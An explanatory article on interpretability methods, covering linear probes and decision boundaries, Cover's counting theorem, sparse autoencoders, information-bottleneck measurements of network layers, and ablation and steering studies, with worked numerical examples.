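# Sparse features, information bottlenecks and decision boundaries in neural network activations

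## Activations, features, bottlenecks and boundaries: the basic ideas

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation, and in a large language model it contains several thousand numbers. Developers design the training procedure but don't choose what any of these numbers should mean, which is determined during training. Interpretability research tries to work out afterwards what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does.

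Much of that research focuses on activations. Some researchers split them into features, directions that each stand for some property of the input or the output. Others measure how much information about the input each layer keeps, and look for a bottleneck where most of it disappears. Still others look for boundaries, the surfaces where a small change to the activation changes the network's answer. All of them treat an activation of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently as an arrow from the origin to that point.

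### From text to activations

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. Each layer then adds to that vector in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

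h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each earlier position, uses these weights to average transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" can bring in information from "France". An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the resulting list by a second matrix to return to the original size. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero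 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers in the long middle list are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is a natural candidate for a unit of meaning. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a feature there can lie along any direction. Finding it requires a method for choosing directions.

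### Probes and their boundaries

A linear probe is the simplest such method. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, say French sentences and sentences in other languages, and fits a weight vector w and a single number b. The probe's score for an activation x is

w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive score counts as French, a negative one as something else. The decision boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The division matters because doubling both w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary at all.

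If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, then ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. An activation at (4, 2) has a score of 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and lies 10/5 = 2 units from the boundary, on the French side. An activation at (1, 1) has a score of −3 and lies 0.6 units from the boundary, on the other side. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w. Moving two units from (4, 2) in the direction of −w, which is (−0.6, −0.8), leads to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0. A move of any length at right angles to w, along (4, −3), leaves the score unchanged.

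There are several ways to find w and b. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and chooses the w and b that make the correct labels most likely, usually with a penalty on large weights. A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. It sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other, and places the boundary midway between the two averages. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used both methods to separate correct from incorrect medical answers in four open models of two to eight billion parameters. The two methods did about equally well, and a more flexible nonlinear probe did not do meaningfully better.

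Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If two French sentences score 10 and 1 and two non-French sentences score 2 and −3, the French sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so changing b doesn't affect it. A probe can therefore have a high AUC and still misclassify many examples because its boundary is in the wrong place.

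The model also has its own decision boundaries. At the last step, the logits are linear in the activation (ignoring rescaling), so the boundary between two candidate tokens is again a hyperplane. At an earlier layer, the boundary is curved because the remaining layers are nonlinear. The only general way to find it is to move an activation in some direction, run the rest of the model and see when the output changes. A probe's boundary need not match any of the model's boundaries.

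### Perfect separation is cheap

In d dimensions, a hyperplane can split any d + 1 points in general position under any labelling. (General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.) If the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, it is enough to find w and b such that w·x + b equals the label at every point. Each point gives one linear equation, and the d entries of w plus b make d + 1 unknowns. General position makes the equations independent, so up to d + 1 of them always have a solution.

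A linear probe on a residual stream with d = 4,096, a common size, has 4,097 parameters. Fitting it to a thousand prompts gives a thousand equations in 4,097 unknowns, so the probe can separate those prompts perfectly whether they are labeled by topic or at random.

In the plane the guarantee covers three points. Four can defeat it: if opposite corners of a square share a label, no line separates the two classes. Thomas Cover worked out how quickly the guarantee decays in the 1960s. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, state his counting formula for hyperplanes through the origin, and allowing a bias b amounts to adding one dimension. Written for a probe with a bias, the number of labellings of n points that a hyperplane can separate is

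C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

out of 2ⁿ labellings in all. For four points in the plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. For four points at the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the ones where opposite corners match.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof, which adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points yields two labellings if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift either way puts that point in either class. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings yield two. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

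Exactly half of all labellings of n examples in d dimensions are linearly separable when n = 2(d + 1). *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. For large d, the separable fraction drops abruptly as n passes this point. When d is 4,096, practically every labelling is separable at 7,500 examples, half are at 8,194, and practically none is at 9,000.

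Cover also studied generalization to new points, calling a point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that fit the training data perfectly put it in different classes. With a thousand training points in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. But his analysis assumed random labels, and he noted that it left out two things that help in practice: examples of one category tend to cluster together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. A probe that predicts well on new data does so because of structure like this, but you can't tell from its training accuracy whether the structure exists.

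Researchers test probes on examples kept out of training and compare them with probes trained on meaningless labels. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used both checks on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had responded to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests mostly by asking for clarification. The aim was to find out whether the model's activation just before the first word of its response predicted which requests these would be. The activation had 8,192 entries, so a probe was bound to fit 100 examples perfectly. On held-out examples, the probe's accuracy was 0.87, where chance was 0.5, and in all but the earliest layers it beat 200 reruns with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 when trained on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses, so a good part of the signal was probably the ambiguity of the requests themselves.

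In the medical experiments, Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels, to check that the real probe was detecting correctness and not an accidental pattern in the activations. This check can miss memorisation. In a test of grammar, for example, the same word may appear in both the training set and the held-out set, and a probe that has memorised the word will label it correctly in both. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a control task that gives each word type a fixed random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If accuracy on the control task is nearly as high, the probe's success is little evidence that it detects grammar.

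A held-out set from the same source as the training data can also share its incidental patterns. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on one set of medical exam questions and tested it on two others without retraining, its AUC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on the other. Rewriting the original questions in different styles lowered the AUC by only about 0.10. They suspect that the probe had partly learned patterns specific to the original dataset.

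### More features than dimensions

Probes can find only what someone thought to label, but principal component analysis doesn't need labels. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a variance of 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so PC1 is the direction (1, 1) and accounts for 90% of the total variance. PC1 may still be unimportant to the network's output, which could depend entirely on the other 10%.

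A space of d dimensions has at most d principal components, but a language model may well track more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does, using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Directions that aren't at right angles interfere with each other. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, a feature active at strength 1 along the first produces a spurious reading of −0.5 along each of the others. Interference is usually much weaker in high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically interfere at a strength of about 1/64, so a model could use far more than 4,096 directions as long as only a few are active at a time.

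If networks use superposition, single neurons should be hard to interpret, because each takes part in many features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too, and researchers still disagree about whether language models use superposition.

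A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed for activations of this kind. It learns a dictionary of m feature directions, with m much larger than d, and learns to rebuild each activation from a handful of them. The encoder gives each feature i a strength:

z_i = ReLU(u_i·x + a_i)

Each feature therefore works like a small probe, with its own weights u_i and offset a_i, and is silent on one side of its boundary. The decoder adds up the feature directions v_i in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector c:

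x̂ = c + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + z_m v_m

Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1‖v_1‖ + z_2‖v_2‖ + … + z_m‖v_m‖)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises total feature strength. The number λ sets their relative weight. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but as Barez and colleagues point out, the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so it cannot guide training. Including the lengths ‖v_i‖ stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match, which would not reduce the number of active features.

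Here is the calculation for a two-number activation x = (2.3, 1.6) and a dictionary of four features. To keep it short, we set each feature's encoder weights equal to its direction and set c to zero.

| Feature direction | Offset | Score before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.66 | 2.0 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −0.88 | 0 |

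Two features are active, and the rebuilt vector is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, for a loss of 0.31. The first two features could have produced the same vector at strengths 2.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would then have been 0.38. Minimizing the loss therefore selects one decomposition from the many that would rebuild the vector equally well. The loss does not measure whether the features are meaningful. Researchers hope that the decomposition with the lower penalty is also the more meaningful one, but they have to check this feature by feature.

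Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

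### Information and bottlenecks

Probes and SAEs both look for information in a particular form, as a direction. Mutual information takes no account of form. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so four equally likely possibilities carry 2 bits. The mutual information between X and T is the amount by which knowing T reduces the uncertainty about X:

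I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Mutual information between activations and labels is different from the accuracy of a linear probe. For example, if four equally common activations lie at the corners of a square, and each pair of opposite corners has its own label, then the activation determines the label and the two share the full 1 bit of information. But a linear probe can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

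A representation that keeps everything about its input has done no work of selection. The information bottleneck objective makes this precise. For an input X, a representation T and a target output Y, it looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

so that every bit kept about the input costs 1, and every bit about the target earns β. Suppose that X is one of four equally likely words (cat, dog, car, bus) and that Y is whether the word names an animal or a vehicle. Here are four possible representations, with β = 2:

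| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether the word starts with "c" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording only the category gives the lowest value. Recording only the first letter compresses the input just as much, but it leaves all of the uncertainty about Y because "cat" and "car" share a first letter and belong to different categories. Showing that a bottleneck is useful therefore requires showing that it keeps information about the output as well as discarding information about the input. For any β below 1, the best choice is to record nothing, so the ideal bottleneck depends on the value of β that the researcher picks.

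In a plain chain of layers, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost. In a transformer, attention can restore information lost at one position by bringing it from another, so a bottleneck at one token is weak evidence of a bottleneck in the whole model.

### Present, used, controllable

Finding information in an activation shows only that the information is present. A stronger claim is that the model uses it, and a still stronger one is that changing it changes the model's behaviour predictably. Each claim needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect this information as easily as any other.

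The standard way to test whether a network uses something is ablation, which means removing it and seeing what changes. Ablating a direction with unit vector v from an activation x leaves x − (x·v)v. In the worked example, the probe's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (4, 2) has 4 units of it, so ablation leaves (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). To ablate one SAE feature, the researcher subtracts its strength times its direction from the activation. Ablating a neuron or an attention head usually means replacing its output with zero or with its average value.

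After the ablation just described, every activation gets the same probe score, −10, so that probe is useless, but the information may still be there along other directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment on multilingual models, reports that removing several estimated language directions at once cut the original probe's accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three models, while a retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) concludes more generally that ablating a single probe direction cannot show whether the model needs the information. If behaviour stays the same, the model may have relied on another copy of the information. If behaviour changes, the direction had some influence, but the ablation did not remove all of the information.

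Even a probe that predicts well may rely on features that matter little to the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the direction of a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. Ablating features that the probe shared with the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone gave little indication of which features it shared with the model.

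Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Suppose the first prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the second asks the same about the Colosseum, and the measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If the measure is 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second, and 2 on the second after patching, the patch has recovered (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75% of the difference. Copying the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer "Paris", while copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original activation was necessary. A patched activation is usually less artificial than an ablated one because it comes from a real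 input, but a researcher can also patch in a constructed vector that the model would never produce.

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama illustrates all three claims with one direction, the average activation before a request for clarification minus the average before any other response. Ablating it at every layer cut the rate of such requests from 42% to 18% on one half of the prompts and from 46% to 10% on the other half, while ablating a random direction made almost no difference. For the reasons just given, ablating a single direction shows that it influences the model's responses, but doesn't show that the ablation removed all the model's information about a prompt's ambiguity.

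For the third claim, Jalal-Kamali added multiples of the direction to the activation at layer 40. At strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, the rate was 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. Predictable control should produce a steady rise like this, and it appeared on prompts that had not been used to find the direction. But the typical activation at that layer had a length of 12.1, so an addition at strength 12 was about as long as the activation itself. The text stayed fluent even then, but strengths of 3 and −3, which raised the rate by 10 points and lowered it by 24, are a better guide to what the direction does in ordinary use.

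## Measuring how much information each layer keeps

Ordinary training may lead a network toward the ideal representation that the information bottleneck objective describes, one that keeps only the part of the input needed for the output. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tested this hypothesis in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). For each layer, they estimated how much information its activation T carries about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct label, I(T;Y). They plotted these two quantities against each other on a graph called the information plane, where each layer is a point that moves during training.

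### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a small network, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, to sort patterns of twelve binary digits into two classes. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could run all of them through the network. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with the number of its bin, which turned each layer's activation into a list of bin numbers. They then calculated the mutual information from how often each list occurred. If all 4,096 patterns had different lists, I(X;T) would be 12 bits. If the patterns produced only two lists, each equally common, it would be 1 bit.

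Early in training, information about both the input and the label rose. Information about the input then fell over a longer period. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting phase and the compression phase. They proposed that deep networks perform well on new data because of compression, and that compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples.

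Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019). But when they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the lowest and highest values, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using an estimator that places a small Gaussian around each activation instead of sorting activations into bins.

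### How a tanh unit appears to forget

A single unit is enough to show where the difference comes from. Suppose that a unit multiplies its input x by a weight w and outputs tanh(wx), and that x is equally likely to be −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Eight equally likely inputs carry 3 bits. With 30 bins, the top bin holds every output above 0.933 and the bottom bin every output below −0.933. Here is what happens as the weight grows (the outputs for negative inputs are the same with a minus sign):

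| Weight | Outputs for 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 | Bins in use | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025, 0.050, 0.075, 0.100 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.462, 0.762, 0.905, 0.964 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 4 | 1.8 bits |
| 5 | 0.987, 0.99991, 0.9999994, 0.999999996 | 2 | 1 bit |

Networks usually start training with small weights, which then grow, so the measured information rises and then falls. But the eight outputs in each row all differ, so the exact output identifies the input, and the true mutual information stays at 3 bits. Saxe and colleagues did the same calculation for an input with a bell-shaped distribution, and the measured information again ended at about 1 bit, which is enough to give little more than the sign of the input.

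A ReLU unit with the same inputs loses information because it outputs zero for all four negative values, so its true mutual information is 2 bits. As the weight grows, the positive outputs move further apart and occupy more bins, so the measured value rises to 2 bits and stays there. The measurements therefore show a clear compression phase for the unit that loses no information, but none for the ReLU unit.

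### Why the true value is no help

The mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and the activation T is H(T) − H(T|X). In a network without randomness, the input determines the activation, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the activation. For continuous inputs, that entropy is generally infinite. For example, if a unit's output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of its infinitely many binary digits adds one bit. A finite value requires limiting the precision, and the value depends on the limit chosen. Dividing the range into 30 equal bins gives 4.9 bits, a thousand bins give 10, and a million give 20.

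With only 4,096 possible inputs, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is finite, but it is the same for every layer throughout training. Two input patterns almost never produce exactly the same activation in a tanh network, so each layer keeps all 12 bits, and a graph of the true values would show no movement along the input axis.

The estimates track how tightly the activations cluster at the chosen resolution. This clustering could matter if later layers were unable to distinguish nearby activations, but nothing in these networks rounded the activations or added noise to them. Saxe and colleagues also point out that networks computing the same function can receive different estimates. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling one layer's weights and offsets and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles the activations in between, which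 spreads them over more bins.

They also tested whether the randomness of small batches causes compression, as had been proposed. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, produced about as much compression in tanh networks as training on small batches. The results did support one part of the original idea, that hidden layers lose information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. The layers lost this information even where their total information about the input was rising, but this happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

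### Networks whose patterns can be counted

One way around the problem is to study networks whose activations are discrete. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such units has at most 2ᵈ possible patterns, so its entropy cannot exceed d bits. Researchers can estimate that entropy by counting how often each pattern occurs, without choosing bins.

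The sample still has to be large enough. A thousand examples can contain at most a thousand patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. A layer of twenty independent units, each on half the time, carries 20 bits, so the estimate would miss about half the information. In simulations with a thousand examples, the estimates began to fall below the true value at seven or eight units. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that the roughly 800 held-out examples of the original 4,096-pattern task are enough for layers of up to seven units, and that 10,000 images are enough for ten. By the same reasoning, a layer of eight units with 8-bit outputs would need about 10³⁵ examples.

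Within these limits, a large majority of the experiments showed compression, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its highest value. One network that classified MNIST digits with 96.8% accuracy kept only slightly more than log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, in its last hidden layer, so it had reduced the images to little more than one pattern per digit.

However, in the networks whose training they show in detail, information about the input was highest after the first pass through the data, with no initial rise. A binary network with random weights already produces varied patterns, while in a tanh network with small random weights, nearly all activations fall into the few bins around zero, as in the first row of the table above. The binning may therefore also have caused part of the early rise in input information in the 2017 experiment.

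Compression also did not reliably go with better performance. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the penalty on large weights and compared each network's final I(X;T) with its accuracy on held-out data. For one architecture on MNIST, the rank correlation was −0.76, so networks with less information about the input tended to be more accurate. For another architecture, on pictures of clothing, it was +0.86. I(X;T) can fall because a layer has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn what matters.

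These are the most trustworthy measurements of compression in trained networks, but the method does not extend to a language model layer with thousands of continuous values.

### Rebuilding a layer's input

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder can rebuild a layer's input from its output, which is more practical for larger networks than measuring mutual information. They studied nine convolutional image classifiers, including VGG16 and ResNet50. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of its input. The decoder's score, R², is the share of the variance in these patches that it recovers on images it wasn't trained on. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

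In seven of the nine networks, R² declined with depth, from close to 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last (excluding layers that process a single position at a time). Much of this apparent compression follows from the sizes of the layers and the variety of their inputs. Four layers of ResNet50 had identical dimensions but scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. For each of them, Spiridonov and colleagues counted the principal components needed to account for 98% of the input variance and divided that count by the number of output channels. The results were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer with the fewest components per channel kept the most information.

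They also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while giving it the same inputs. The average score changed little, with random weights scoring between 0.04 lower and 0.10 higher depending on the network. In 10 of 13 networks (the original nine plus four trained on smaller images), the random weights preserved slightly more of the input. The information lost at a layer therefore depends little on what that layer has learned, though training in earlier layers does shape its inputs.

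R² is always finite, but it isn't mutual information, as acknowledged in the paper. A more flexible decoder recovers more from the narrow layers, so the linear scores are only lower bounds. R² also gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, so a layer could score close to 1 and still have lost a faint detail that the label depends on.

### Language models during pretraining

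Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) returned to the information plane in *Learning is Forgetting* and applied it to language models. They used OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each checkpoint of the models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

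The estimator is a softened version of binning. It scales each activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and compares it with 100 randomly chosen directions. A softmax turns the 100 similarities into shares that add up to 1, with closer directions getting larger shares. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a probability distribution. Its entropy, divided by the maximum possible, measures how evenly the activations spread over the 100 directions.

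Conklin and colleagues estimate information about the input by taking this entropy and subtracting the average entropy among activations that share the same current token. If activations at the word "bank" were spread as widely as activations in general, "bank" would add nothing to the estimate. They estimate information about the output the same way, but group activations by the next token. They repeat the analysis with groups of two, three and four tokens. They also average over all layers, which hides differences between them, such as the sharp drop in entropy that some language models show in their middle layers.

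In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the estimates followed the two phases. Information first increased, and then information about the input slowly fell. In the 7-billion model, the second phase began at about the time its prediction error started to level off. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the compressed state that the larger models approached. Size is not the only factor, since in another family, Pythia, the 6.9-billion model was still expanding late in training while the 1.4-billion model compressed. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model.

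Across 47 finished models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with the average score on six benchmarks (0.52). The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07). Information about which of two answers people preferred predicted the average score better (0.76).

This method still has the estimation problem. The 100 directions act as blurred bins, and Conklin and colleagues present their figures as a basis for comparing models, not as true entropies. Using 50 directions or other texts changed the values but left the two phases in place. Because the estimator ignores length, growing activations cannot create a false compression phase as they do in a tanh unit. But a drop in measured information means only that activations for different tokens overlap more at this coarse resolution, so a probe might still tell the tokens apart perfectly.

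The paper's description of these models as "optimally compressed" also needs qualifying. The paper compares them with the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y), a looser limit than the true information bottleneck curve, which was too hard to compute for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. The line is a guaranteed limit only if X is the whole input. When X is reduced to the last few tokens, an activation can contain information about the next word that came from earlier in the text.

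Some methods of measuring information encourage the two phases they report. *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) estimates mutual information in language models using an objective that first rewards information about the input, then gradually shifts its weight to information about the label. The paper reports fitting followed by compression, but this schedule encourages that order, and its step size controls how fast fitting gives way to compression.

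### What survives to the output

Information in the residual stream passes through one more bottleneck, the model's answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied this step in three models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model pictures of three to ten simple objects, many with added visual noise, and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a particular object, such as a blue cylinder. An ideal bottleneck for this question would keep whatever affects the answer and drop everything else, including the number of other objects.

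The full list of logits has more entries than the last activation, so converting the activation into logits generally loses nothing. The narrowing comes from keeping only the highest logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream and on different numbers of top logits, chosen as multiples of the number of layers (33 to 41, depending on the model). These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

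| Input to the probe | Type of noise (accuracy) | Size of the target object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top logits, 2 per layer | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Top logits, 15 per layer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", contained little information about the scene. The paper describes noise as recoverable even from these two, but for Qwen the accuracy on noise type was barely above chance. With around seventy logits, however, the probe could usually predict the target's size and could predict the number of other objects with some accuracy. The probes could recover properties of the target whether or not the question mentioned them, though they did better on the ones it mentioned. In a separate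 test on photographs, about 500 logits were enough to predict whether a person was present with 92% accuracy, even though the question was about something else.

Some of this information is available to ordinary users, because several companies let them see the top 20 logits for each answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probes to 20 logits, the probes still did better than chance on many properties. With the roughly 70 logits described above, they identified the target's size 66% of the time. These probe results show that the information reaches the output, but they don't show that it influences the answer.

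### Adding noise to find out what a network needs

The methods so far measure information in an unmodified network. Another approach is to add a bottleneck and observe which information the network can do without. The bottleneck could be a written description that replaces the activation, but it is usually random noise, which also makes the mutual information finite.

Schulz and colleagues introduced information bottleneck attribution in 2020 to show which parts of an input matter for a particular output. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, restate the method, which takes a trained network and mixes noise into one layer. For each entry t of the activation, it computes

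t̃ = λt + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the entry passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The information cost of an entry is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the mixture and pure noise. Suppose that t is 2 and that the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cost is then zero at λ = 0, 1.2 bits at λ = 0.5 and 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 it is infinite, for the same reason that mutual information is infinite in a network without noise.

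The method then adjusts every λ to maximise

I(T̃;Y) − β I(T̃;X)

The weight β here multiplies the penalty on information about the input, so a larger β lets less information through, the reverse of its role in the original objective. Adding up the penalties at each location of an image gives a map of the regions whose information was useful enough to keep despite the penalty.

The map depends on β. Suppose that letting one region through uses 2 bits and supplies 1 bit about the label, that letting another through uses 2 bits and supplies 0.3, and that the contributions add up. At β = 0.1, both regions are worth including, since 1 − 0.1 × 2 and 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 are both positive. At β = 0.3 only the first is, and at β = 0.6 neither is. The network and the image are the same in all three cases, so a single map shows only which regions matter at the chosen β.

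Zhu and colleagues make this objection and add two more. The random noise makes results vary between runs, and because the KL divergence is never negative, the map doesn't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. They were proposing a rival method, but the dependence on β follows directly from the formula. More fundamentally, the network wasn't trained with this noise, so its behavior when the noise is added may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

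### Training with a price on communication

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) avoids that worry by including the bottlenecks from the start of training. The model is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and gives each one its own residual stream. Only attention moves information between patches, so Murphy placed a bottleneck on the output of each of the model's 36 attention heads. A small encoder converts the head's output into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, the model draws a random sample from it, and a decoder converts the sample into an update for the residual stream. The training loss includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence between this Gaussian and a standard one. This penalty is zero for a head that sends the same standard noise for every image.

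The KL divergence is an upper bound on the information in the message, so this design avoids the estimation problem. It does so by adding real noise to the network.

On images from 100 categories, the transformer reached 69.2% accuracy with no attention and 78.2% in its ordinary form. With about one nat (1.44 bits) of communication for every ten patches, accuracy was one or two percentage points higher than with no attention, and one nat per patch added about two more. More than half of the benefit of attention therefore required more than one nat per patch.

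Lowering β increased the number of heads that sent information, from one at β = 10 to four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that resembled other parts of the same image. To test this, Murphy copied randomly chosen patches to 4, 16 or 64 other places in their images, and the head's message shifted further as the number of copies grew. Two more models trained from different random starting points also developed a head that responded to repetition.

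Each value of β produces a different network and therefore a different explanation. At β = 10, attention consists of one head that detects repetition. A similar head appears at β = 4 and, less clearly, at β = 1, where most of the active heads do something else. The simple explanation is accurate for the network that Murphy trained at β = 10, but the ordinary transformer sends far more information through many more heads.

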